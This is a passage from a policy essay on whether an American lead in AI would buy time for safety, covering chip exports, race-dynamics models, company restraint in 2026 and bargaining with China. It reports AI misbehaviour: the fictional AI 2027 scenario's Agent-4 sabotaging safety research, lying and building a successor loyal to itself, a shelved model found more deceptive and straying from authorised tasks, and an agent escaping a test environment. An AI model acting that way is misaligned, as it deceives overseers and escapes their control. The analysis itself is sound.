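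On the four questions, the plan comes out like this:

| Question | Answer in the plan | What is refused or left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| How large a lead, and over whom? | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance over every competitor | No size in months or any other unit |
| What is the lead for? | Prosperity, military strength and setting the world's standards; also early warning of dangers | Silent on using it to buy time or to bargain for limits |
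| What restraint follows, and who accepts it? | Export controls on adversaries; screening of synthetic DNA | Refuses heavy regulation; silent on a pause or treaty |
| What sets it off, and who judges? | Nothing | Silent |

The administration became less tolerant of state AI laws later in 2025. The plan had promised not to interfere with prudent state laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

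### Selling chips to China or withholding them

The administration's supporters disagreed about how to measure a lead. Amodei measures it by the time China would need to catch up, so every advanced chip sold there shortens it. Sacks has suggested judging the race by the share of the world's AI that runs on American technology. By that measure, a Chinese company that buys an American chip adds to the lead.

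Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same case in more detail. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to another make, so selling in China keeps Chinese developers tied to an American product. Huang says about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they had to use chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, they would improve Huawei's software, and Huawei could then sell the result around the world. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He put that market at about $50 billion, so Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling there. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

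Supporters of denial point out that China's AI companies admit they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Amodei adds that Beijing is determined to build its own chip industry whatever Washington sells. If so, the dependence that Huang hopes for would last only until Chinese chips were good enough. The United States also could not switch off chips already in Chinese data centres if relations got worse, though it could stop selling new ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison goes too far, because most buyers want chips for ordinary business, but it conveys his objection to treating market share as the goal.

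Much of the disagreement is about how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 3 million chips and that Nvidia's and Huawei's are equally good. If Huawei can make only 1 million, it will sell all of them whatever Nvidia does. Allowing Nvidia to sell another million doubles China's supply and takes no business from Huawei. If Huawei can make 3 million, the same sale leaves China's supply unchanged and takes a third of Huawei's business.

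If the estimate of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites is right, the first case is much closer to the truth for now. The second becomes more plausible as Huawei builds factories, so the answer also depends on when AI becomes decisive. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2027, as Amodei did, should care most about the chips China has next year, while someone who expects decades of ordinary commercial competition has better reason to worry about Huawei's future customers.

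Sacks and Huang have a stronger case for selling American chips to countries other than China. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia that cannot buy them may well turn to Chinese chips when they are available. Amodei's coalition would also spread American technology abroad, so the remaining dispute over these countries is mostly about how to prevent smuggling and stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power.

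### The H20 and the H200

The government went back and forth before mostly deciding to allow sales. The argument began over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to fit within Biden's export limits. It has about 15% of the raw computing power of the H100, then a standard chip for training frontier models, but it moves data to and from memory slightly faster. That makes it poor for training but fairly good for running models, which matters more now that reasoning models use so much computation after training.

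- **April 2025:** The administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales.
- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department dropped Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.
- **July 2025:** Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. This was nine days before the White House published its passage on denying chips to adversaries.
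- **August 2025:** Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying.
- **December 2025:** Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, in return for 25% of the proceeds. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.
- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department agreed to consider H200 licences case by case. Exporters had to show that American buyers would not go short, and China could receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers had bought.

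Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the July decision by saying that China would not get even America's third-best chips and that the aim was to make Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The H200 is harder to defend this way because it was only one generation behind Nvidia's best chip when Trump approved it, and a company with enough H200s can train a frontier model.

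Beijing's response weakens the arguments on both sides. It has told Chinese companies not to buy American chips and does not intend to let them become dependent on those chips, which weakens the case for selling. But if China turns the chips away, allowing their sale also does less damage to the American lead than Amodei fears. In practice, Beijing can let in as many American chips as its companies urgently need and protect the rest of the market for Huawei.

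These decisions are also the best available evidence of how the administration would use a lead in bargaining. Lutnick linked the H20's return to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets, and the H200 decision brought a promise of revenue. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had expected the stronger side to trade its advantages for restraint, but in both cases the administration gave up part of its advantage in chips without asking China to limit its AI.

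### Guardrails in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Altman publicly agreed. Trump rejected a slowdown the next day in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces", which he did not identify, and wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that there could be guardrails but named none.

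Trump also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. It might, if the risk is what China would do with better AI, or if the leader uses its advantage as a warning period. But winning does nothing to stop the winner from losing control of its own systems, which was a large part of what Amodei wanted time to prevent.

At the end of the month Trump invited AI executives to the White House and said afterwards that they had signed a voluntary accord. Under the accord, the industry would in effect police itself, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force". He has tried to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", so the name does not refer specifically to systems far beyond human ability. The task force coordinates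 federal work on AI so that America "continues to lead the World" and protects Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Associated Press also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. The task force is also to consult consumer and religious groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Because an intelligence chief is well suited to judge how far behind China is, the task force could in principle advise the president on when the country could slow down without losing its lead, but Trump has not given it that job.

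In November 2026, shortly after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the country should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he called the risks manageable, was open to working with Democrats on safeguards and said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided the rules did not leave the country in "a deep second position". He also claimed that China had no comparable limits.

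That last claim is wrong as stated. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and developers there must test their models before offering them to the public. But those rules mostly cover political content, and Trump would have been closer to the truth if he had meant limits on how capable a model may be.

Taken literally, his condition would allow quite a lot of regulation. A rule that delayed American companies by two months would not put them in a deep second place if they were several months ahead, and it could take effect immediately rather than after victory. This resembles Amodei's buffer. But it was one answer in a television interview, and Reuters notes that the level of safeguards he would accept remains unclear. He did not say how large a lead he wanted to keep or who would measure it. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful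 management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", so a guardrail would have to be fairly weak to satisfy both statements.

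## Whether a country in the lead would slow down

Aschenbrenner and Amodei assume that a country far enough ahead in AI would use some of its lead to be careful. Trump has not promised to do this, and a country with enough of a lead to be careful may still choose not to be. Researchers have studied the question with mathematical models for more than a decade. The conduct of the leading AI companies in 2026 also provides some evidence.

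### A model in which the leader does slow down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model works like this:

- A team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
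- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will let the leader win as long as

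*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%, so the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the leader raised its safety to 50%, the second team could win by cutting its own to just under 40%. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.6 raises the leader's safety to 75% and lowers the chance of disaster to 25%.

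A lead of 1 equals the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions, so these leads can be converted into months. If full precautions took ten months, the two leads would be one month and six months, and the leader would need an eight-month lead to be completely safe. If they took 24 months, a six-month lead would allow a safety level of 31%. The lead needed for complete safety therefore depends on how long safety work takes, which nobody knows.

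So far, the model supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei. But the leading country in the model uses its whole lead for safety because a narrow win is worth as much as an easy one. A government that wants "unquestioned" dominance would keep more of its lead and be less safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines the racing view as giving a country two priorities, avoiding limits on its own frontier development and slowing its competitors'. To slow down, a government that had followed the first priority for years would have to reverse it just when it seemed to be succeeding.

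In the model, the race also ends when somebody wins. Anthropic argues in *2028* that competition with China has no finish line and will be "an ongoing contest for advantage". If so, a country that uses its lead to slow down over one dangerous AI model will have less of that lead left when the next one arrives.

The second team's enmity matters most in this calculation, because that team decides whether to cut corners. A strategy that increases the American lead could therefore make the race more dangerous if it also made Beijing more afraid of losing. For example, if the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.45 while China's enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 75% to 56%. Amodei's 2024 plan to help people in autocracies undermine their governments could well have that effect.

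### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster before the teams' capabilities are drawn. It depends on what the teams will know when they choose their precautions:

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
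| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)*k*] if μ < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

With two teams, μ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 0% if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each team knows every team's. Halving the enmity reduces the 33% to 19% and the 42% to 23%. With five teams and full enmity, the chance is at least 60% in all three cases.

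Knowing the teams' relative positions in the race is dangerous because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions. This is a problem for a government that plans to use its lead to slow down, since it has to measure the lead before it can decide how much of it to use.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model that is more favourable to openness. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and this can outweigh the danger of their learning that they are close. In the model, sharing information about capabilities is safer than keeping it private, except in highly "decisive" races, where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Aschenbrenner expects a race of this kind, because he thinks a lead of a few months could settle it.

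### When a lead makes things more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, the country that is behind can also cause the disaster by using a risky technology early instead of waiting until it understands it better. It waits if it is only moderately hostile or too far behind to have much chance, but gambles on early use if it is very hostile and fairly capable. In that case, the danger to both countries falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

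A simplified example, using the values from the earlier model, shows why. Suppose that a gamble gives the trailing country a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster, and that otherwise the leader wins safely. Gambling is worthwhile if

*we* > *d*(1 − *e*).

| Trailing country | Enmity | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Does it gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, mildly hostile | 0.2 | 30% | 20% | No |
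| Capable, very hostile | 0.8 | 30% | 20% | Yes |
| Far behind, very hostile | 0.8 | 4% | 20% | No |

A medium-sized lead may therefore be the most dangerous, because a hostile rival would be losing but could still win by taking risks. China could be in that position if it were a few months behind. It might be less willing to take those risks if it were several years behind or not behind at all. If the leader expected its rival to take such risks, it would also have a reason to hurry, which would leave it less time to be careful.

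*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes "risk compensation". When countries are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can persuade a country to use them, which cancels some or all of the benefit. This matters for Amodei's buffer because democracies would use it for safety research. If the research made a powerful system seem just safe enough to use, the overall danger might hardly change.

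Fear of a disaster may not be enough to make a country slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Suppose that the side that goes first gains *V*, the side that comes second loses *L*, and whoever goes first has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in which each side loses *D*. The expected value of going first is *V* − *pD*, and the expected value of letting the rival go first is −*L* − *pD*. The expected loss from a disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. This is a version of Tegmark's "suicide race" in which both sides race despite understanding the danger.

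A lead can change that. If the leader can wait, reduce its risk of disaster from *p* to *q* and still go first, waiting gains it (*p* − *q*)*D*, so the larger the possible disaster *D*, the stronger its reason to wait. This is the best theoretical case for wanting a lead. It works only if the leader believes that the danger is real, that the extra time will reduce it and that the rival won't arrive first.

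### Two endings to one decision

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how superintelligence might arrive. It has two endings, which depend on whether a committee decides to slow down. *AI 2027* describes this decision in more detail than Aschenbrenner or Amodei does, but because it is fiction, neither ending is evidence of what real officials would do.

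In the scenario "AI 2027", by September 2027 an American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that is better than any human at AI research. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers have signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some safety research when they add random noise to it, which could mean the noise is disrupting deliberate sabotage. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4 and return to its weaker predecessor.

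A whistleblower leaks their concerns, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Opponents of a slowdown tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that the United States would lose its lead if work stopped. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. When DeepCent has fallen three months behind, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Supporters of gaining a lead first hope for this kind of opportunity, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and in 2030 AI systems kill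 almost everyone.

In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and AI 2027 describes what this costs:

1. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, establishes that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down.
2. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, but Safer-1 manages only 20-fold.
3. In November, to protect its shrinking lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry in emergencies, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies. They sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.
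4. By December, the lead has gone anyway, and the two companies' systems are about equally capable.
5. With five times DeepCent's computing power, OpenBrain is slightly ahead again by February 2028.

In the story, the Americans can give up their lead in models because they still have a lead in chips. If a real slowdown worked the same way, the number of months between the best models would understate how cautious a country could be. But the government in the story has to take over most of an industry to use those chips, and the companies' leaders cooperate.

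The United States also abandons caution in the second ending. The president's AI adviser gives him three options: do nothing, race hard or make a deal with China. The president chooses to race. When superintelligence arrives in April 2028, some safety researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. People keep control of AI because the safety work happens to have succeeded.

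If two of the six members who vote to continue changed their minds, the result would be 6–4 the other way, leading to the second ending. The six include executives whose company would lose by stopping. The authors think slowing down was the better choice but do not recommend the second ending as a plan. They also conclude that a Chinese rival a few months behind would push the United States to press on despite warning signs.

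In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan from a group including Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, with companies in several countries moving slowly towards superintelligence. Larsen wants development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. No measured American lead is long enough to allow that much delay.

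### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead come from quite different methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one index. In January 2026 it compared when American and Chinese models had reached the same scores. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

| Source | Date | Method | Chinese lag |
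|---|---|---|---|
| USCC | November 2024 | Opinions of people in the industry | At least one year; two according to Alibaba's chairman |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Comparison of DeepSeek's models with older American ones | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Dates on which models reached the same index score | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | The company's summary of existing estimates | At least several months |

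Some of the difference comes from timing. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap grows until a Chinese company matches it, so two researchers who use the same method a month apart can get different answers. The choice of tests also matters. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may do better on familiar tests than on new kinds of work, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

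Outside evaluators also mostly compare released models. OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra by September 2026 but did not release it, so a ranking of public models would have missed it. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

The biggest problem with these comparisons is that they measure how long ago the leader reached its rival's current level, while a government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long its rival will take to catch up. If a Chinese model released today matches an American one from seven months ago, but American companies have been advancing twice as fast, Chinese companies will need 14 months at their present speed to reach the current American level. Amodei believes that AI progress has accelerated sharply since about the summer of 2026. If American companies have accelerated more than Chinese ones, the usable lead may be longer than the published figures.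 If Chinese companies speed up as well, or steal a model, it could be much shorter.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI provided the clearest example of restraint. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

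The decision cost OpenAI something, and nobody forced it to make it. But the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks for a replacement. Delaying a release is also very different from slowing development, as a three-month example shows:

| | Delay a release by three months | Stop development for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Wait three months | Wait three months |
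| The company's researchers | Can use the new model to build the next one | Stop building the next one |
| The next model | Arrives on time | Arrives three months late |
| Lead over a rival that keeps going | Unchanged | Three months shorter |

A delayed release can protect the public from misuse, but it does little to reduce the danger of losing control of a model the company is using internally. The delay may even lengthen the national lead, since Chinese companies cannot train their own models on the outputs of a model they cannot access. A company that delays a release therefore hasn't shown that it would give up any part of a lead.

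A limited release can still be useful. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Anthropic says that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The partners gained time to prepare, and Anthropic did not have to slow its research.

OpenAI came closer to slowing development in September, when it suspended work on its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. This is better evidence that a company will accept a competitive disadvantage when it has proof of danger. But OpenAI was reacting to an accident in its own systems, while a leader using a buffer would have to slow down on weaker evidence, before anything had gone wrong.

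The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, arguing that spending more on safety was no longer enough. In January he had thought only a slight moderation was possible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

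Karpf's objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. But people who want a lead for safety expect the leading company to be able to slow down, so they would hope to see it call for a slowdown. The call would be stronger evidence for their view if Anthropic had slowed down first. Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, just as OpenAI asked every frontier company in November to agree to its proposed limits on AI.

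In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. *Time* magazine reported that the new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is very close to Amodei's buffer, applied to one company. It also leaves both judgements to people who would lose out from a delay, and who could always decide that the company's lead was too small.

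On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers complained that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want faster progress. The signatures show how little outsiders trusted the company, but they are not new evidence about its conduct. The February decision is stronger evidence, because it removed a promise that would have applied whatever competitors did.

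On balance, the events of 2026 suggest that a frontier company will hold back a model that fails its tests, and may stop work for a time after a serious accident. They give much less reason to expect a company to slow down for months because it is ahead. They also provide little evidence about how governments would act, since no government ordered any of these delays.

### American rivals and antitrust law

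Aschenbrenner recognised that a lead over China does not let an American company pause if an American competitor is close behind. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 follow-up to the scenario, depicts two such competitors, each one month behind OpenBrain.

The 2013 model gives the same result if enmity can differ between rivals. Suppose again that dropping all precautions saves ten months. A Chinese company seven months behind, with an enmity of 0.8, would let the leader reach a safety level of 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%. An American company one month behind, with an enmity of 0.2, would limit the leader to 0.1/0.2 = 50%. The American company constrains the leader more, despite its lower enmity, because it is so close. Export controls could therefore double the Chinese company's lag without making the leader any safer.

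American companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A good motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not defend such a rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

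On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove a conspiracy. It would be much stronger if the companies signed a schedule for holding back their models. The suit could therefore discourage the kind of detailed agreement that would make a slowdown work.

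Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests ways to organise safety talks without one. This suspicion has some basis, because companies that agreed to release models more slowly could also spend less on competing and keep their prices high, and outsiders would struggle to tell caution from collusion. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

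Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, because such sharing rarely restricts competition. It would be less useful for a joint slowdown. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, but that assurance does not stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. An exemption passed by Congress could block such lawsuits. Congress could also require outside inspectors and set an expiry date, which would make it harder for companies to use a safety agreement as a cartel.

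A law that slowed every American company would avoid most of these problems. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, and a competitor one month behind cannot overtake them by ignoring it. Companies can also campaign for such a law together, because the courts generally protect joint appeals to the government from antitrust claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for such legislation in November and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Because several American companies are so close together, requiring them to hold models back is much more likely to work than relying on them to do so voluntarily.

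## Whether China would accept terms from behind

A US law could slow every American AI company, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would offer China a share of AI's benefits if it stopped competing. They expect China to accept because it will be losing the race.

The United States made a similar offer in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. Once the controls were running, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Baruch's terms were more generous than those proposed for AI, because the leader would have disarmed too. But Stalin had good reason to think he could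 catch up within a few years, so the episode is weaker evidence of how a country would respond to a lead that looked permanent.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call the trouble with such offers a commitment problem. It arises when two countries would both prefer a deal to a fight, but one will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can stop it. The standard account is Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

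In Fearon's model, two countries divide something worth 1 a year. One of them is getting stronger. It would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ in every later year, and the winner would take everything from then on. War costs the weaker country *c*, and a benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit now. The rising country can be as generous as it likes this year. From next year it will use its new strength to leave its rival only just enough to make fighting pointless. The weaker country therefore does better to attack at once if

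δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, the war would cost the weaker country 1, and the two sides are evenly matched this year. Holding everything forever is worth 10, so attacking now is worth half of that, minus the cost of the war, or 4.

| Rising country's chance of winning from next year | Value of attacking now | Most the weaker country can get from peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
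| 55% | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 80% | 4 | 1.9 | Attack |

If the rising country could commit permanently to an even split, each side would get 5 and neither would want a war. In the second row it cannot, so they fight. The weaker country fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. Better intelligence would not prevent the war, because the two governments already agree about who will be stronger.

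Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. In each, the problem comes from a large, rapid shift in power, and Aschenbrenner forecasts such a shift. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as some RAND researchers expect, the first row is the better guide and ordinary bargaining may work.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. He sees a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone had superintelligence. A country with that advantage could break any treaty it had signed, since by definition nobody could punish it. A reader who had spent part of the year on the same question replied that the chance was below 10%, because it is hard to remove an enemy's ability to strike back.

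Nuclear weapons also make war a terrible option for the weaker side. If the loss from war in the example were 10 instead of 1, the weaker country would accept any terms rather than fight. This is a good reason to doubt that China would start a war over AI. Some specialists, including Burdette and Demelash in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rate the risk as low. But a government that will not start a war can still refuse a deal, and it can interfere in ways that would harm it less than war.

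### Making the promise believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states, an act the paper calls "trampling". They think convincing rivals would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Countries often show good faith by making a sacrifice. That works badly here because a country that planned to dominate its rivals would gain more from keeping them calm until it was ready than an honest country would, so it would make the same sacrifice and break its word later. Public promises have a similar weakness. A government normally keeps them partly to protect its reputation, but a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might not care about its reputation.

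Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest point out that new leaders arrive and existing ones change their minds, especially once great power is within reach. Beijing saw Iran accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and Trump withdraw from the agreement in 2018. It also saw Libya give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and NATO aircraft help rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011. An American president who offered China a share in superintelligence would have to explain why this deal would last longer.

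Patell and Guest see more promise in measures that would make breaking the promise costly or impossible:

- The United States could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. The assets would have to be worth more than world domination, which is a lot to ask of an escrow account.
- Developers could train American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help with trampling. Nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove the training.
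- Chips could carry hardware that prevents certain dangerous capabilities. It may take several years to develop, and an AI that was merely good at science could still invent a weapon.

China would also have to verify such measures, by confirming that the American systems it could see had these limits and that there were no hidden systems. Ruling out hidden systems would probably require tracking computing power across the United States. The United States would find that hard to allow if it wanted to keep its lead by guarding its secrets, as Aschenbrenner advises.

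Patell and Guest reply that China does not have to be fully convinced. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is about to get one, or that America would use it to trample China. If Beijing puts the probabilities of these at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it, the overall danger is 10%. If it also values its survival at 100 and the harm from American retaliation for sabotage at 8, sabotage is worthwhile, provided that it works. Reassurance that halved the last probability would reduce the danger to 5%, and Beijing would do better to wait. If Beijing were certain of the first two points, the same reassurance would only reduce the danger from 40% to 20%, and sabotage would still be worthwhile.

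Doubt of this kind makes an attack less likely, but it does not make China more likely to accept the terms. A government that sees a 5% chance of being overpowered has little reason to give up its own frontier AI to avoid that risk. Patell and Guest want to prevent a war, which takes much less persuasion than getting a great power to stop competing.

The benefits on offer might persuade China to accept. Delaney thinks a share of the wealth from superintelligence would be very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, if the promise were credible. Karl Mueller of RAND lists three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects: protecting the projects, threatening to retaliate, and offering rewards and reassurance, such as agreements to share technology.

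At least one rival has accepted lopsided terms while falling behind. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. He could take the risk because the Soviet Union kept thousands of other nuclear warheads, so its survival did not depend on American goodwill.

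China's nuclear arsenal could play the same part if AI leaves it intact, and Fearon thinks it will. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will give no country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles. Nobody could test such a system realistically, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its weapons from networks.

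China can safely accept the leader's offer while it can still retaliate, but nothing forces it to. Once it can no longer retaliate, it has strong reason to accept but no reason to believe the leader's promises. The offer is most likely to succeed if AI threatens China's prosperity and influence but not its deterrent. America would then have a large lead, but not the decisive one Aschenbrenner wants.

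### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

China might also act before the lead became decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any capable country in its position would. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. Like Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*, they expect countries to see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a danger to their survival, and so to threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed. Since every country would expect this, none could safely try to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

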